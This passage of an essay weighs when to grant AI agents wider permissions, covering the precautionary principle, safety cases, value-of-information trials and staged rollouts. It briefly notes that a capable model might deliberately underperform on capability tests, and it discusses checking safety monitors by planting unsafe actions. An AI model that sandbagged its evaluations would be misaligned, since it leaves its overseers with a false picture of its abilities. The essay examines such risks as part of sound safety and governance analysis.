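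The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection to the precautionary principle, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that refusing to act has risks too, so a principle that forbids every option that might cause serious harm also forbids refusing. People who think the principle gives them clear advice are usually considering the risks on only one side.

A precautionary rule that considers only the new system can keep a weaker safeguard in place. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than users did when asked for approval. Such a rule would still have kept user approval, because the classifier's miss rate is uncertain. Similarly, if driverless cars are in fact safer than human drivers, more people die each year that regulators hold them back to wait for more evidence.

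Daniel Steel replied to this objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring precautions to be proportionate, which involves two tests. The first is consistency, which means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. If a plausible story about serious harm is enough to block System B, a plausible story about the harm of blocking it must count too. When both stories meet the standard, that version of the principle can't guide the decision, and people need one that requires more serious harm or stronger evidence. The second test is efficiency, which means choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes the first test. Often that will be a limit or an extra safeguard rather than a refusal.

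Steel's reply works when one choice could do much more harm than the other, for instance when granting the permission could cause a catastrophe and refusing it would only cost money. Sunstein accepts something similar, since in the same book he defends special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They therefore disagree mostly about which cases fit this description. It is hard to argue that an ordinary coding assistant does, because a careless agent and a tired human reviewer can both delete a database.

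Kolt and colleagues compare regulating AI with responding to a pandemic. Lockdowns and border closures work best early, when officials know least. By the time officials have good information, the disease may have spread too far. Regulators who wait to understand an AI system's effects could likewise intervene too late. This is a good reason to act early against harm that spreads faster than anyone can contain it, but most permissions don't create that kind of harm. An operator who can revoke an agent's credentials within a minute loses little by waiting to see what it does, unless the agent can do lasting damage in that minute.

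### Who has to prove what

Precautionary rules don't specify how much evidence is enough or who has to supply it. Several industries use safety cases to answer both questions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of using a system in a particular setting are acceptably low. A developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and the system is assumed to be unsafe unless the case is convincing. Regulators in nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals require an approved safety case before they license certain facilities.

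Under this starting assumption, uncertainty blocks the permission. Suppose a developer must show with 95% confidence that its system fails at most once in 1,000 tasks. System A meets this standard exactly and gets the permission. System B doesn't get it at first, because its developer can show this with only 90% confidence. After B completes 83 tasks without a failure, that confidence reaches 95% and B gets the permission too.

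One practical reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have more information and expertise than regulators, as Buhl and colleagues point out. Another is that if missing evidence counted in a system's favor, a developer who suspected a test would go badly would do best not to run it. This reason for blocking holds even for people who reject maxmin and the precautionary principle.

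*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that AI companies have not met this burden. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, but the views are their own. They examined the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. Most of these policies call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, and the companies use tests to decide whether it has.

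The paper's main complaint is that a test establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do, but the policies treat a low score as if it showed that the ability was absent. Users may later get more out of the model with better prompts or further training, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. To illustrate the problem, the paper adds missing qualifications to the companies' own sentences, changing models that "pose" a severe risk to models that "we assess to" pose one. It also finds that none of the five policies includes a way to estimate how likely the tests are to miss something.

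Collman and colleagues also object to how the companies handle poorly understood dangers. Anthropic's policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand that ability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that developers should give a poorly understood risk a wide estimate rather than exempt it. They want developers to publish the total risk they expect to cause, how reliable their safeguards are, how often their tests miss dangers and how much remaining risk they would accept.

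The criticism of the tests is sound, and a reader can accept it without sharing the authors' view that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. But it is a criticism of written policies, and a company can allow for missed dangers in practice without saying so in its policy. OpenAI, for one, also replaced its policy in April 2025.

The obvious objection to this approach is that no system could meet a strict burden of proof. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers might have to show that the chance of catastrophe during a deployment is below, for example, 0.1%. By the 3/n formula, showing this through testing alone would take 3,000 complete deployments without a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people, which would take 30 million years without such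 an event to show. If developers had to rely on testing, either limit would amount to a ban.

Other industries work to limits like these. Zamalloa-Chion (2025) collected dozens of them, with help from a language model, in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*. American rules for space launches, for instance, allow a one-in-a-million risk per launch to the most exposed member of the public. But engineers in these fields mostly rely on calculation, redundancy and an understanding of how the parts fail, and much of that is unavailable for a learned model.

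Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that could replace long testing. A developer could argue that the system can't cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it reliably behaves as intended, or that other trustworthy AI systems vouch for it. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 examples of these arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. Buhl and colleagues likewise write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities.

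The objection is right about some permissions and wrong about others. A developer can make a strong case that an agent without database credentials won't delete the database, but can't make a comparable case for a highly capable agent with broad internet access. Collman and colleagues would accept that result, since they think a developer who can't justify the risk should stop. Those who disagree have to argue that the benefits justify a risk nobody can bound, which is a clearer debate than one about whether the system passed a test.

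A burden of proof can also produce paperwork without improving safety. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A British inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod military aircraft recommended "risk cases", so that reviewers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose that an independent team write a risk case alongside every safety case, to look for what the developer left out.

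### When the arguments justify a block

These arguments apply only if the uncertainty could change the decision, so the range has to include failure rates at which the permission would be a mistake. A tool that suggests email subject lines might give a bad suggestion once in 100 tries or once in 10,000, but its users can see each suggestion and ignore it, so the permission is reasonable at either rate.

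Clusters of failures justify a block when many failures together do more harm than the same failures would apart, when they could happen before anyone can respond, and when the extra expected harm exceeds the benefit of the permission. Insurance, a cap on the number of tasks, or a quick way to withdraw the permission can remove the problem without new evidence about the failure rate.

Wide uncertainty about the failure rate is a good reason to refuse wider permissions when the operator has evidence that the rate could be as high as the top of the estimated range, and when the expected harm at that rate would outweigh the benefit. The case for refusing is strongest if an attacker or an interested party can influence the chance of failure. The operator should also specify in advance what evidence would change the decision, because otherwise someone can choose a worst case that gives the answer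 they want.

Precaution supports refusing wider permissions when the possible harm is catastrophic or permanent, there is a plausible way for it to happen, and refusing carries no comparable danger. Refusal must also be the least burdensome precaution that works, and it isn't if a spending limit or a backup would be enough.

A burden of proof supports a block when the developer could produce the missing evidence with reasonable effort and hasn't, because refusing wider permissions gives the developer a reason to produce it. If nobody can produce the evidence, the permissions stay blocked by default, and whoever sets the burden is in effect deciding that the benefits aren't worth an unknown risk. That may well be right for an agent that could cause mass deaths, but for one that could only misfile invoices, it would mean giving up useful work to avoid correctable mistakes.

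## When uncertainty is a reason to run a trial

An operator who can't justify granting a permission on current evidence can let the system do a small amount of work first and decide afterwards. Whether such a trial is worthwhile depends on the *value of information*, which is how much a piece of evidence improves the expected outcome of a decision.

Suppose a test has several possible results, e₁, e₂ and so on. The value of seeing the result before choosing an action *a* is

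VOI = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ E[u(a) | eₖ] − maxₐ E[u(a)].

The first term is the highest expected utility available once the result is known, averaged over the possible results. The second is the highest expected utility available by acting now.

### Why free evidence doesn't hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this quantity is never negative if the evidence costs nothing. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should guide action better than one based on less. Frank Ramsey had worked out a version of the proof in the 1920s but did not publish it, and Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a related argument in 1931.

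The proof is that someone who sees the test result before choosing can take a different action after each result, or ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway, while someone who chooses now must take a single action whatever the test would have shown. Mathematically, an average of maximums can't be lower than the maximum of the averages. The two are equal only if one action is best after every possible result, so a test has value only if it could change the decision.

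Skyrms spells out the theorem's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The decision-maker must expect to update correctly on the result and then choose the best action. The test also mustn't change the thing it measures. Skyrms's example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and checks that it is dry by lighting it. A trial that let attackers study an agent would break the same assumption, because the agent would fail more often afterwards than it did in the trial.

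In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz goes further and calls the general conclusion false. In one case, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography learns the villain's name for free, which spoils the novel. Most of the other cases involve somebody who has predicted the person's choice and set the payoffs accordingly. These cases matter for decision theory but have little bearing on whether to try out a coding agent.

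Good's theorem also covers only people who maximize expected utility with a single probability distribution. Operators who follow the maxmin rule may refuse free information, and *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise probabilities.

### Five hundred tasks

A system may do harm during a real trial. The two systems from the beginning show how that harm compares with the benefits of a trial. System A is known to fail once in 1,000 tasks. System B's failure rate has a 90% chance of being 1 in 10,000 tasks and a 10% chance of being 91 in 10,000.

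Suppose each task is worth 1 and each failure causes a loss of 1,200. Both systems then lose 0.2 per task on average, because 1 − 1,200 × 0.001 = −0.2. An operator who had to make a permanent decision today should refuse both. But B may be either a good version that gains 0.88 per task or a bad one that loses 9.92. Deploying B becomes worthwhile if the chance that it is bad falls from the current 10% to below about 8.1%.

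Now let the operator try B on 500 tasks, with the option of 100,000 more.

The trial costs 100 on average (500 × 0.2), but it earns 500 if nothing goes wrong and loses about 5,000 if B is bad.

B completes the trial without a failure about 86% of the time. The good version does so 95% of the time and the bad version only 1%. A clean trial therefore reduces the chance that B is bad from 10% to about 0.12%. The expected failure rate falls to about 1.1 in 10,000, and each further task then earns 0.87 on average, or about 87,000 over 100,000 tasks.

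If B fails during the trial, the operator can stop and lose nothing more. The whole plan is therefore worth

0.857 × 86,700 − 100 ≈ 74,000.

In the formula, the best action without a trial is to refuse, which is worth 0, so nearly all of the 74,000 is value of information. An operator who could learn with certainty and at no cost which version B is would expect to gain 79,200. The trial provides about 94% of that.

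The trial is worthwhile even on a small scale. Each later task adds about 0.74 to the value of the plan, so the gains make up for the expected loss of 100 if the operator has at least 135 more tasks for B to do.

For System A, the same trial also costs 100 but can't change the decision, so it isn't worth running. A has a 61% chance of completing 500 tasks without a failure, and an operator who deploys any system that passes would then lose about 20,000. The clean run is good news about B only because the operator had reason to think B's failure rate might be far below its expected value.

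Wide uncertainty therefore counts in B's favor here, but only because the range includes rates on both sides of the break-even point of 8.3 failures in 10,000 tasks. Suppose the good version of B failed 9 times in 10,000 and the bad version 19 times. The average would still be 1 in 1,000, but neither version would be worth deploying and the trial would have no value.

Exactly one failure in the 500 tasks is about equally likely under either version, so the chance that B is bad stays at 10%. In that case the operator should run another trial, which is worth as much as the first.

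### When failures go unnoticed

The calculation assumes that the operator notices every failure. If it notices only some of them, a clean trial is weaker evidence.

| Share of failures noticed in the trial | Value of the plan if the operator knows this share |
|---|---|
| All | 74,000 |
| Half | 67,000 |
| One in 10 | 16,000 |
| One in 20 | Not worth running |

The decline is slow at first because 500 tasks is more than B needs. The bad version fails so often that the operator will probably catch it even after missing half of its failures.

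An operator that overestimates its ability to detect failures does much worse. Suppose it believes it would notice every failure but would actually notice none. The trial then always looks clean, so the operator deploys B, expecting to earn 87,000. But B still has its original 10% chance of being bad, and the operator loses about 20,000 on average. This is worse than not running the trial, and Good's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the operator is misreading the result.

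The remedy is to test the safeguards as well as the system. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) suggests planting unsafe actions and counting how many the safeguards catch. If they catch 59 out of 59, the operator can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of actions like the planted ones. Waiting for real cases takes far longer. If 1% of actions are unsafe, the system must take about 7,200 actions for a 95% chance that at least 59 are unsafe. However, planted actions don't show how common unsafe actions are or whether real ones look similar.

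### When trial tasks are easier than real ones

Operators usually start a trial with easy tasks. Suppose either version of B is only a tenth as likely to fail on a trial task as on a real one. The operator then needs about 5,000 trial tasks without a failure to learn as much as 500 real ones would have shown. The longer trial needn't cost more money, since the expected damage per task is also lower, but it takes ten times as long. Even a longer trial won't help if the bad version fails only on tasks that the trial leaves out, as in the earlier sandbox example.

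A trial can be too easy simply because it handles fewer cases than full deployment would. Srivastava gives the example of an invented company that uses AI to handle refunds. One case in 100 is unsafe, each unsafe case that gets through costs $200, and the company will accept expected losses of $300,000 a year. Its reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe cases they see.

In a pilot with 300 cases a day, the reviewers check everything, and the expected loss is about $33,000 a year. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, they can check little more than a third, and the expected loss rises to about $828,000 a year, even though the AI system is no less reliable. The company couldn't have detected this problem by checking that the pilot stayed within the loss limit, because at 300 cases a day it would have done so even with no reviewers.

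Srivastava therefore doesn't let evidence from a narrow permission count toward one that gives the system more authority or less human review. Evidence gathered at a lower volume may count, but only if someone states and tests the assumption that it carries over. That seems right as a default, though the framework's thresholds are Srivastava's own and no organization's results support them yet.

### When one failure is irreversible

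Now suppose B's first failure would leak a secret, causing a loss of 1 million, and later failures would add no further loss because the secret would already be out. The trial has a 14% chance of at least one failure, so its expected loss is about 143,000.

Even the good version fails about ten times in 100,000 tasks, so it is almost certain to leak the secret eventually. No trial result, not even a clean one, could justify the full permission, so the trial has no value.

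This changes if the operator can get the information without the danger. In a *shadow run*, the system decides what it would do with real cases, but nobody carries out its decisions. If a shadow run reveals failures as well as a live one does, the operator learns which version B is without leaking anything. Even if B is the good version, the operator still can't give it the full permission, but it can consider a smaller one, such as 100 tasks. The good version has only about a 1% chance of failing in 100 tasks, which may be an acceptable risk if the tasks are valuable enough. Removing B's access to the secret would be better still, since the original calculation would then apply again.

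### The value of keeping a choice open

In these examples the operator learns by letting the system work. Economists first studied a different case, in which information arrives while the decision-maker waits. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can reduce an activity's net benefit, and that an efficient policy will then usually restrict the activity. Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

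The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the reasoning with a forest example, simplified here. The owner of a forest can turn it into farmland now, for a guaranteed total benefit of 200. Preserving it permanently would be worth either 320 or 60, depending on what scientists find in it. If both outcomes are equally likely, preservation is worth 190 on average, so simply comparing this with 200 favors clearing the forest.

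But the owner can also wait one period to find out whether the forest is valuable. If it is, the owner keeps it and gets 320. If not, the owner clears it late and gets 140. Waiting is worth 230 on average, 30 more than clearing the forest now. That difference is the option value, or *quasi-option value* in the environmental literature. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the owner only compares averages.

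Waiting has option value only when the decision-maker is uncertain, can't undo one of the choices, and will learn something in the meantime. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the uncertainty. An operator who doesn't use System B for a year will know no more about it afterwards, unless somebody else has been using it.

There is little evidence on how large option value is. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. By contrast, in a survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, people required compensation of more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement to give up a year's chance to learn. That survey had only 158 respondents.

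### Expecting to learn doesn't always favor waiting

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) showed that expecting better information is a reason to commit less today in some decisions but not in others.

When a choice is all-or-nothing and irreversible, the prospect of learning more can only make holding back more attractive, because later information has no value to someone who has already committed. Similarly, the more a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways expects to learn before the next round of building, the less land they should pave now.

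In Epstein's model of saving, the prospect of learning more can lead a person to save either more or less. The person divides a fixed sum between three periods and will learn something about investment returns before the second. Spending money now is irreversible, which is a reason to save more and keep more options open. But better information also lets the person invest more wisely later and worry less about the future, which is a reason to spend more today. The person saves more if their risk aversion is low and less if it is high. A firm that has to order machines before it hires workers faces a similar ambiguity.

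Later work has narrowed the exception somewhat. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that expected learning favors flexibility in more cases than economists had generally recognized. The effect holds when information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility, but it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

Permissions for AI systems come in both forms. Publishing a model's weights, which anyone can then copy, is close to Epstein's irreversible choice, and the prospect of better tests next year is a good reason to wait. The number of customers who may use an agent is a matter of degree, and the operator can usually reduce it later. An operator who expects much better monitoring next year might reasonably admit more customers today, because it will be better able to limit the damage.

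### Waiting to learn and deploying to learn

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a large project. The first is about how much time and effort the project will take, which the firm can learn only once the work is under way. The second is about the prices of labor and materials, which change whether or not the firm does anything.

The firm has a reason to wait if prices might fall, but it may have a reason to start if only the work itself can reveal the cost. This holds even when the project looks unprofitable on average, because the firm can stop if the early stages go badly. Likewise, System B is worth trying even though it loses 0.2 per task on average.

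Most uncertainty about a new agent concerns both the model's general reliability and how the agent will cope with the operator's own database and staff. The operator can learn about general reliability by waiting for other users to report problems, but it has to run its own trial to learn the rest. And if every operator waits, there will be no reports to learn from.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines the two kinds of learning in a model of how fast a society should develop a dangerous technology. People learn about the technology's dangers both by developing it further and as time passes. A society that holds back now can still stop later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

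The paper applies this to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, partly to allow time for learning. It judges the call premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. This is a fair point about how much people learn by building things, but it is weaker as a verdict on the letter, because a bad decision can still turn out well. An operator who deploys System B without a trial makes a bad decision, even though there is a 90% chance of being pleased with the result. Judging the letter properly would require asking how likely serious harm seemed in 2023 and how much of the same learning a slower pace would have allowed.

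### What a pilot has to teach

In Tewari's model of AI adoption, uncertainty favors pilots and waiting over immediate deployment. In the model, faster progress can also be a reason to delay. If a company expects much better models next year, but the system it installs today could use only a small part of the improvement, expected progress raises the value of waiting more than the value of deploying.

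In one of Tewari's numerical examples, a company that can capture 20% of future improvement gets 0.117 from a pilot, 0.014 from waiting and −0.098 from deploying. If it can capture 80%, deploying is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Tewari picked these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real companies.

Applying this model to failure rates requires some care. Its pilot improves the company's own skills, such as preparing data and training staff, by a known amount, but reveals nothing about the AI system. Tewari acknowledges that real pilots also show whether an application works at all, and that including this in the model would give experiments a second source of value. All the value of a trial of System B comes from this second source.

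Srivastava's framework uses two quantities from decision theory to value information. The *expected value of perfect information* is the value of learning the truth for certain, and the *expected value of sample information* is the value of a particular experiment. An experiment's information can't be worth more than perfect information, so a pilot that costs more than that can't pay for itself through the information it provides. In one hypothetical case, a live pilot of an agent that issues refunds on its own would cost $200,000, but perfect information about whether to expand it would be worth only $88,629. Srivastava rejects that pilot and recommends a $15,000 shadow run.

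A high estimated value of information doesn't justify a pilot if the results can't change the decision. In another invented case, a company considers a $140,000 pilot for an agent that issues refunds after human approval. The pilot appears to yield information worth $335,104, but the company's risk rules would prohibit the planned expansion whatever the pilot showed. Srivastava therefore recommends redesigning the expansion first.

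A shadow run can reveal errors but not benefits, because nobody acts on the system's decisions. Srivastava therefore assigns the run zero information value for determining whether the system is worth having. Srivastava funds it only for what it shows about risk, without calculating the value of that information.

The zero arises partly because Srivastava treats risk and benefit separately. For System B, the operator already knows that a task is worth 1 and is unsure only about the failure rate. A shadow run that revealed every failure would be worth slightly more than the live trial, because it would provide the same information without the expected loss of 100. If the operator also didn't know whether B's work saved time, it would need a live trial to find out. It often makes sense to look for errors in a shadow run and then for benefits in a small live trial, but the operator should skip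 any step that couldn't change its decision.

### The cost of delay

Every day of testing delays the work a good system would do. Suppose the operator can check 50 of B's trial tasks a day by hand, while a full deployment would handle 1,000. Suppose also that a newer system will replace B on a fixed date, so the operator can't make up the lost days later.

The first 500 tasks take ten days. Suppose none of them fails, and a cautious manager asks for 2,500 more, because 3,000 tasks without a failure would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. The extra tasks take another 50 days. In that time, B would have handled 50,000 tasks and earned about 43,000 on average.

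Even a perfect extra test could prevent an expected loss of only about 1,200. After the first 500 tasks, the chance that B is bad is 0.12%, and a bad B would lose 992,000 over 100,000 tasks. A bad B would also fail about nine times on the first full day, so an operator who was watching could withdraw the permission long before the losses reached 992,000.

Those figures depend on the operator's initial belief that B had a 90% chance of being good. An operator with no basis for that belief would have better reason to ask for the 3,000 tasks, though it should still compare the delay with what it could learn from the additional tasks.

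Delay can also cause harm, as Sunstein argued about refusals. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids spending that can't be recovered but allows irreversible warming. A company that waits may also lose customers to a competitor that deploys first, and in Tewari's model this makes early deployment more attractive.

The cost of delay is a reason to keep trials short and to decide beforehand which results will end them, but it seldom justifies skipping a trial when the system could turn out to be much worse than expected. In B's case, the ten-day first trial cost less than 9,000 in postponed work, while granting the permission without a trial would lose 20,000 on average if nobody intervened.

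## Models of staged rollout

System B was an easy case because its bad version failed so often that 500 tasks would usually expose it. Driverless cars are a harder case because, as Koopman and Wagner point out, uncertainty rules out large-scale deployment, but only large-scale deployment can resolve that uncertainty. A staged rollout can solve this problem if each step is small enough to justify on the evidence from earlier steps.

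### Positive trust balance

A driverless car has a *positive risk balance* if it causes less harm than a human driver would. Koopman and Wagner accept that goal but doubt that any developer can confirm it before deployment. They propose a *positive trust balance* instead. A developer may deploy once it has good reason to expect an acceptable failure rate, even if unacceptable rates remain plausible, as long as it commits to narrowing the range of plausible rates afterwards. Traditional safety engineering is stricter because engineers expect the first car sold to be safe enough for the whole production run without later changes.

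The approach has four parts. The first is validation, which means doing as much analysis, simulation and road testing as is feasible. The second is engineering rigor, which means following established standards for conventional software and avoiding known mistakes in machine learning, such as training a model on the data that will be used to validate it.

The third part is feedback from the field. A developer that isn't sure its cars are safe has to investigate every incident, including near misses, and can't wait for several fatal crashes before fixing anything. Near misses are usually more common than crashes, so they can reveal a problem earlier.

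The last part is a safety culture, which Koopman and Wagner consider essential to the rest. They reject the excuse that a low standard at launch is acceptable because later updates will fix the bugs. They also reject the immaturity of machine learning as a reason to neglect well-known practices for ordinary software.

This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is too much or how large the first fleet may be. Even a small pilot requires someone to decide that the car is safe enough for it. A regulator also has to take the commitment to respond to feedback partly on trust when the cars first go on sale, because it concerns future conduct.

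### Confidence bootstrapping

Aviation offers one way to decide how large a step can be. Flight tests before certification might amount to only 1,000 flights, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. But a regulator certifying a new aircraft at first needs confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they help to justify a larger fleet.

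In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) developed this idea into a method for driverless cars. They ask how likely the system is to get through the next stage without a failure, given its record so far.

The simplest version starts from the uniform prior. The chance of *n* clean tasks is then the average of (1 − q)ⁿ over all failure rates *q* from 0 to 1, or

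∫₀¹ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = 1/(n + 1).

In the same way, the chance of n + m clean tasks is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* tasks are clean after *n* clean ones:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 1,000 clean tasks, an operator who runs another 1,000 has about a 50% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 9% for one who runs only 100 more.

Smaller steps don't make a failure less likely over the whole rollout. If the operator goes from 1,000 tasks to a million, the chance of no failure is the product of the chances for each stage, and the intermediate terms cancel. The result is about 1 in 1,000 whether the operator takes ten steps or 100.

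Expanding in stages limits the damage. An operator who goes straight to a million tasks should expect about 1,000 failures. One who doubles the total each time, and stops after the first stage with a failure, will see about two failures in that stage on average. Increasing the total by a tenth each time reduces this to about 1.1, but takes 73 stages instead of ten. Doubling is therefore the better plan if a failure does little harm and each review takes a week. Neither plan is acceptable if even one failure is intolerable.

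### How much depends on the starting belief

The uniform prior gives no weight to the system never failing in the relevant way. Bishop and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, where the only input is the assessor's initial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults.

The table compares the two approaches by the chance of completing the next stage without a failure. The last three columns give the worst case for different initial beliefs that the system is free of faults.

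| Size of next stage | Uniform prior | 10% belief | 50% belief | 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of all past use | 91% | 90% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Equal to all past use | 50% | 48% | 83% | 97% |
| Five times all past use | 17% | 21% | 65% | 94% |

The uniform rule is roughly as cautious as the worst case for somebody who starts with a 10% belief. The conservative method allows much larger steps for somebody who starts with a 90% belief, but without any such belief it can't guarantee anything about the next stage, however small. As Bishop and colleagues acknowledge, a forecast far beyond past experience depends mostly on the assessor's initial confidence.

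One example starts with a single test car that drives 10,000 kilometers a month. The assessor is 80% confident that the car's accident rate is no higher than one in 100 million kilometers, which is close enough to zero for a short test. If the assessor requires a 90% chance of no accident in each stage, the next stage can cover three times the total distance driven so far. The fleet could grow from one car to three and then nine over three months. Those nine cars could then drive for another 4.3 months.

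Bishop and colleagues think a substantial belief that the system is faultless is plausible for a factory crane with a simple, well-verified safety monitor, but not for a car that has to handle public traffic. Such a belief is no more plausible for a language-model agent's general behavior than for the car, but it may be plausible for the access controls that keep the agent away from a database.

A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. If the next stage may be five times past use, a fixed fleet with one clean year behind it can run for five more years. If the manufacturer adds cars at a steady rate, the same allowance lasts about 1.45 years. Software can spread even faster. If an agent's total use doubles every month, the allowance runs out in about 2.6 months, no matter how long the clean record is.

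### A budget for failures

Under these rules, any failure is a reason to stop. That is too strict for System B, whose good version is worth deploying even though it fails once in 10,000 tasks. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) offers an alternative for companies that release new software features. The company sets a budget for total harm and a maximum chance of exceeding it. Each stage gets a share of that chance. Before each stage, an algorithm uses the results so far to find the largest group of users that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within that stage's share. If the overall maximum is 5% and there are five stages, each share can be about 1%.

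Suppose B's operator can tolerate nine failures in each stage and accepts a 1% chance of a tenth. Because B has a 10% chance of being bad, the first stage can include about 680 tasks. If B completes them all without a failure, the chance that it is bad falls to about 0.02%, and the next stage can include about 41,000 tasks.

That sixtyfold increase is possible only because the operator assumes that B is one of two versions. A third version that failed once in 1,000 tasks would have an even chance of passing the first stage, and would then fail about 41 times in the second. An operator who isn't sure what the possible versions are should take smaller steps than the calculation allows.

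The algorithm also relies on averages over many users and assumes that what happens to one user doesn't affect another. It is therefore better suited to harms such as lost sales than to a leaked password, which could use up the entire budget at once.

### What drug trials require of a stage

Researchers who test new drugs on people face a similar problem, and some of their rules came from disasters. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts a 2006 London trial in which researchers gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412 at the same time. The dose was 500 times smaller than one found safe in animals (Attarwala 2010, *TGN1412*), but all six became critically ill. European regulators issued a guideline in 2007 and revised it after a volunteer died in a 2016 French trial of another drug.

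The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* recommends ways to limit the harm from each stage of an early drug trial. Normally one person in each group receives the drug before the others, and the trial plan states how much the dose may rise from one group to the next. An operator can similarly limit the harm from an AI agent by starting with one customer and capping the number of tasks and the money the agent can spend.

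Researchers must also wait long enough to notice a reaction, and how long depends on how the drug acts and how uncertain they are about it. Even so, side effects of newer cancer drugs may appear after the first treatment cycle, which is why *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* discusses longer observation periods. A coding agent can cause delayed harm too. If it introduces a security hole that nobody finds for six months, a one-week stage will miss it.

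Each stage must also resemble the next one. The TGN1412 trial showed how poorly animal results can predict human ones, and AI pilots can differ from full deployment in less obvious ways. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that people often supervise a pilot more closely than they will supervise the full system, which can hide problems in how the agents work together. An operator who plans to halve the number of reviewers should therefore try the smaller number before adding customers.

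The guideline requires unambiguous stopping rules, written in advance, that specify whether a stop is final or temporary. If a dose triggers one of the rules for halting dose increases, researchers may not repeat that dose with another group. For AI agents, *READY or Not* (2026) describes a test in which the policy on when an agent may act alone is fixed before it is tried on new cases, so nobody can adjust the policy to suit the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents.

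Finally, a staged rollout has to be reversible. The guideline notes that a slow infusion may be better than a single rapid injection, because staff can stop an infusion if something goes wrong. An operator can get a similar advantage by holding an agent's payments for a day before sending them. Switching off the agent or restoring its old settings isn't enough, since neither recovers money it has already sent.

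### How little a valid stage may show

A stage can meet all these conditions and still provide little evidence. In the most common design for early cancer trials, called 3+3, three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious reaction, the next group gets a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves to a higher dose only if none of them has a serious reaction. Otherwise the trial stops.

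Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013) point out in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* that one reaction among three patients is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.8% to 90.6%. A dose that seriously harms 30% of patients has a 49% chance of passing the test.

Researchers accept such weak evidence partly because these trials usually enroll patients with advanced cancer for whom other treatments have failed. The design aims for a dose at which roughly 17% to 26% of patients have a serious reaction, according to *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*. The dose increases also get smaller, traditionally from 100% at first to 33% later.

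Jaki and colleagues recommend statistical designs that use the results from every dose so far. About 55% of patients get the best dose under these designs, compared with 35% under the 3+3 design. Yet 96.7% of the early cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used 3+3, probably because it is easy to explain. AI operators may also be tempted to use a simple rule that ignores most of their data.

The comparison with drugs works best when a wider permission lets the system do more of the same thing. A dose is a single number, and harm usually rises with it, so results at one dose help predict the effects of a slightly higher one. Different kinds of autonomy don't form such a scale. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of one laboratory system that plans new experiments but needs people to move materials, and another that runs an instrument around the clock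 but follows a fixed procedure. Giving an agent more customers is like raising a dose, but letting it make payments for the first time is more like testing a new drug. A clean record with read-only files is weak evidence that the agent will handle money safely.

### Disasters too rare to appear

The main objection to staged rollout is that small stages are unlikely to reveal rare disasters. Suppose an agent causes a disaster once in a million tasks, and its operator runs stages of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tasks. There is about a 90% chance that all three stages will pass without a disaster. If the full deployment then handles a million tasks a day, there is a 63% chance of a disaster on the first day.

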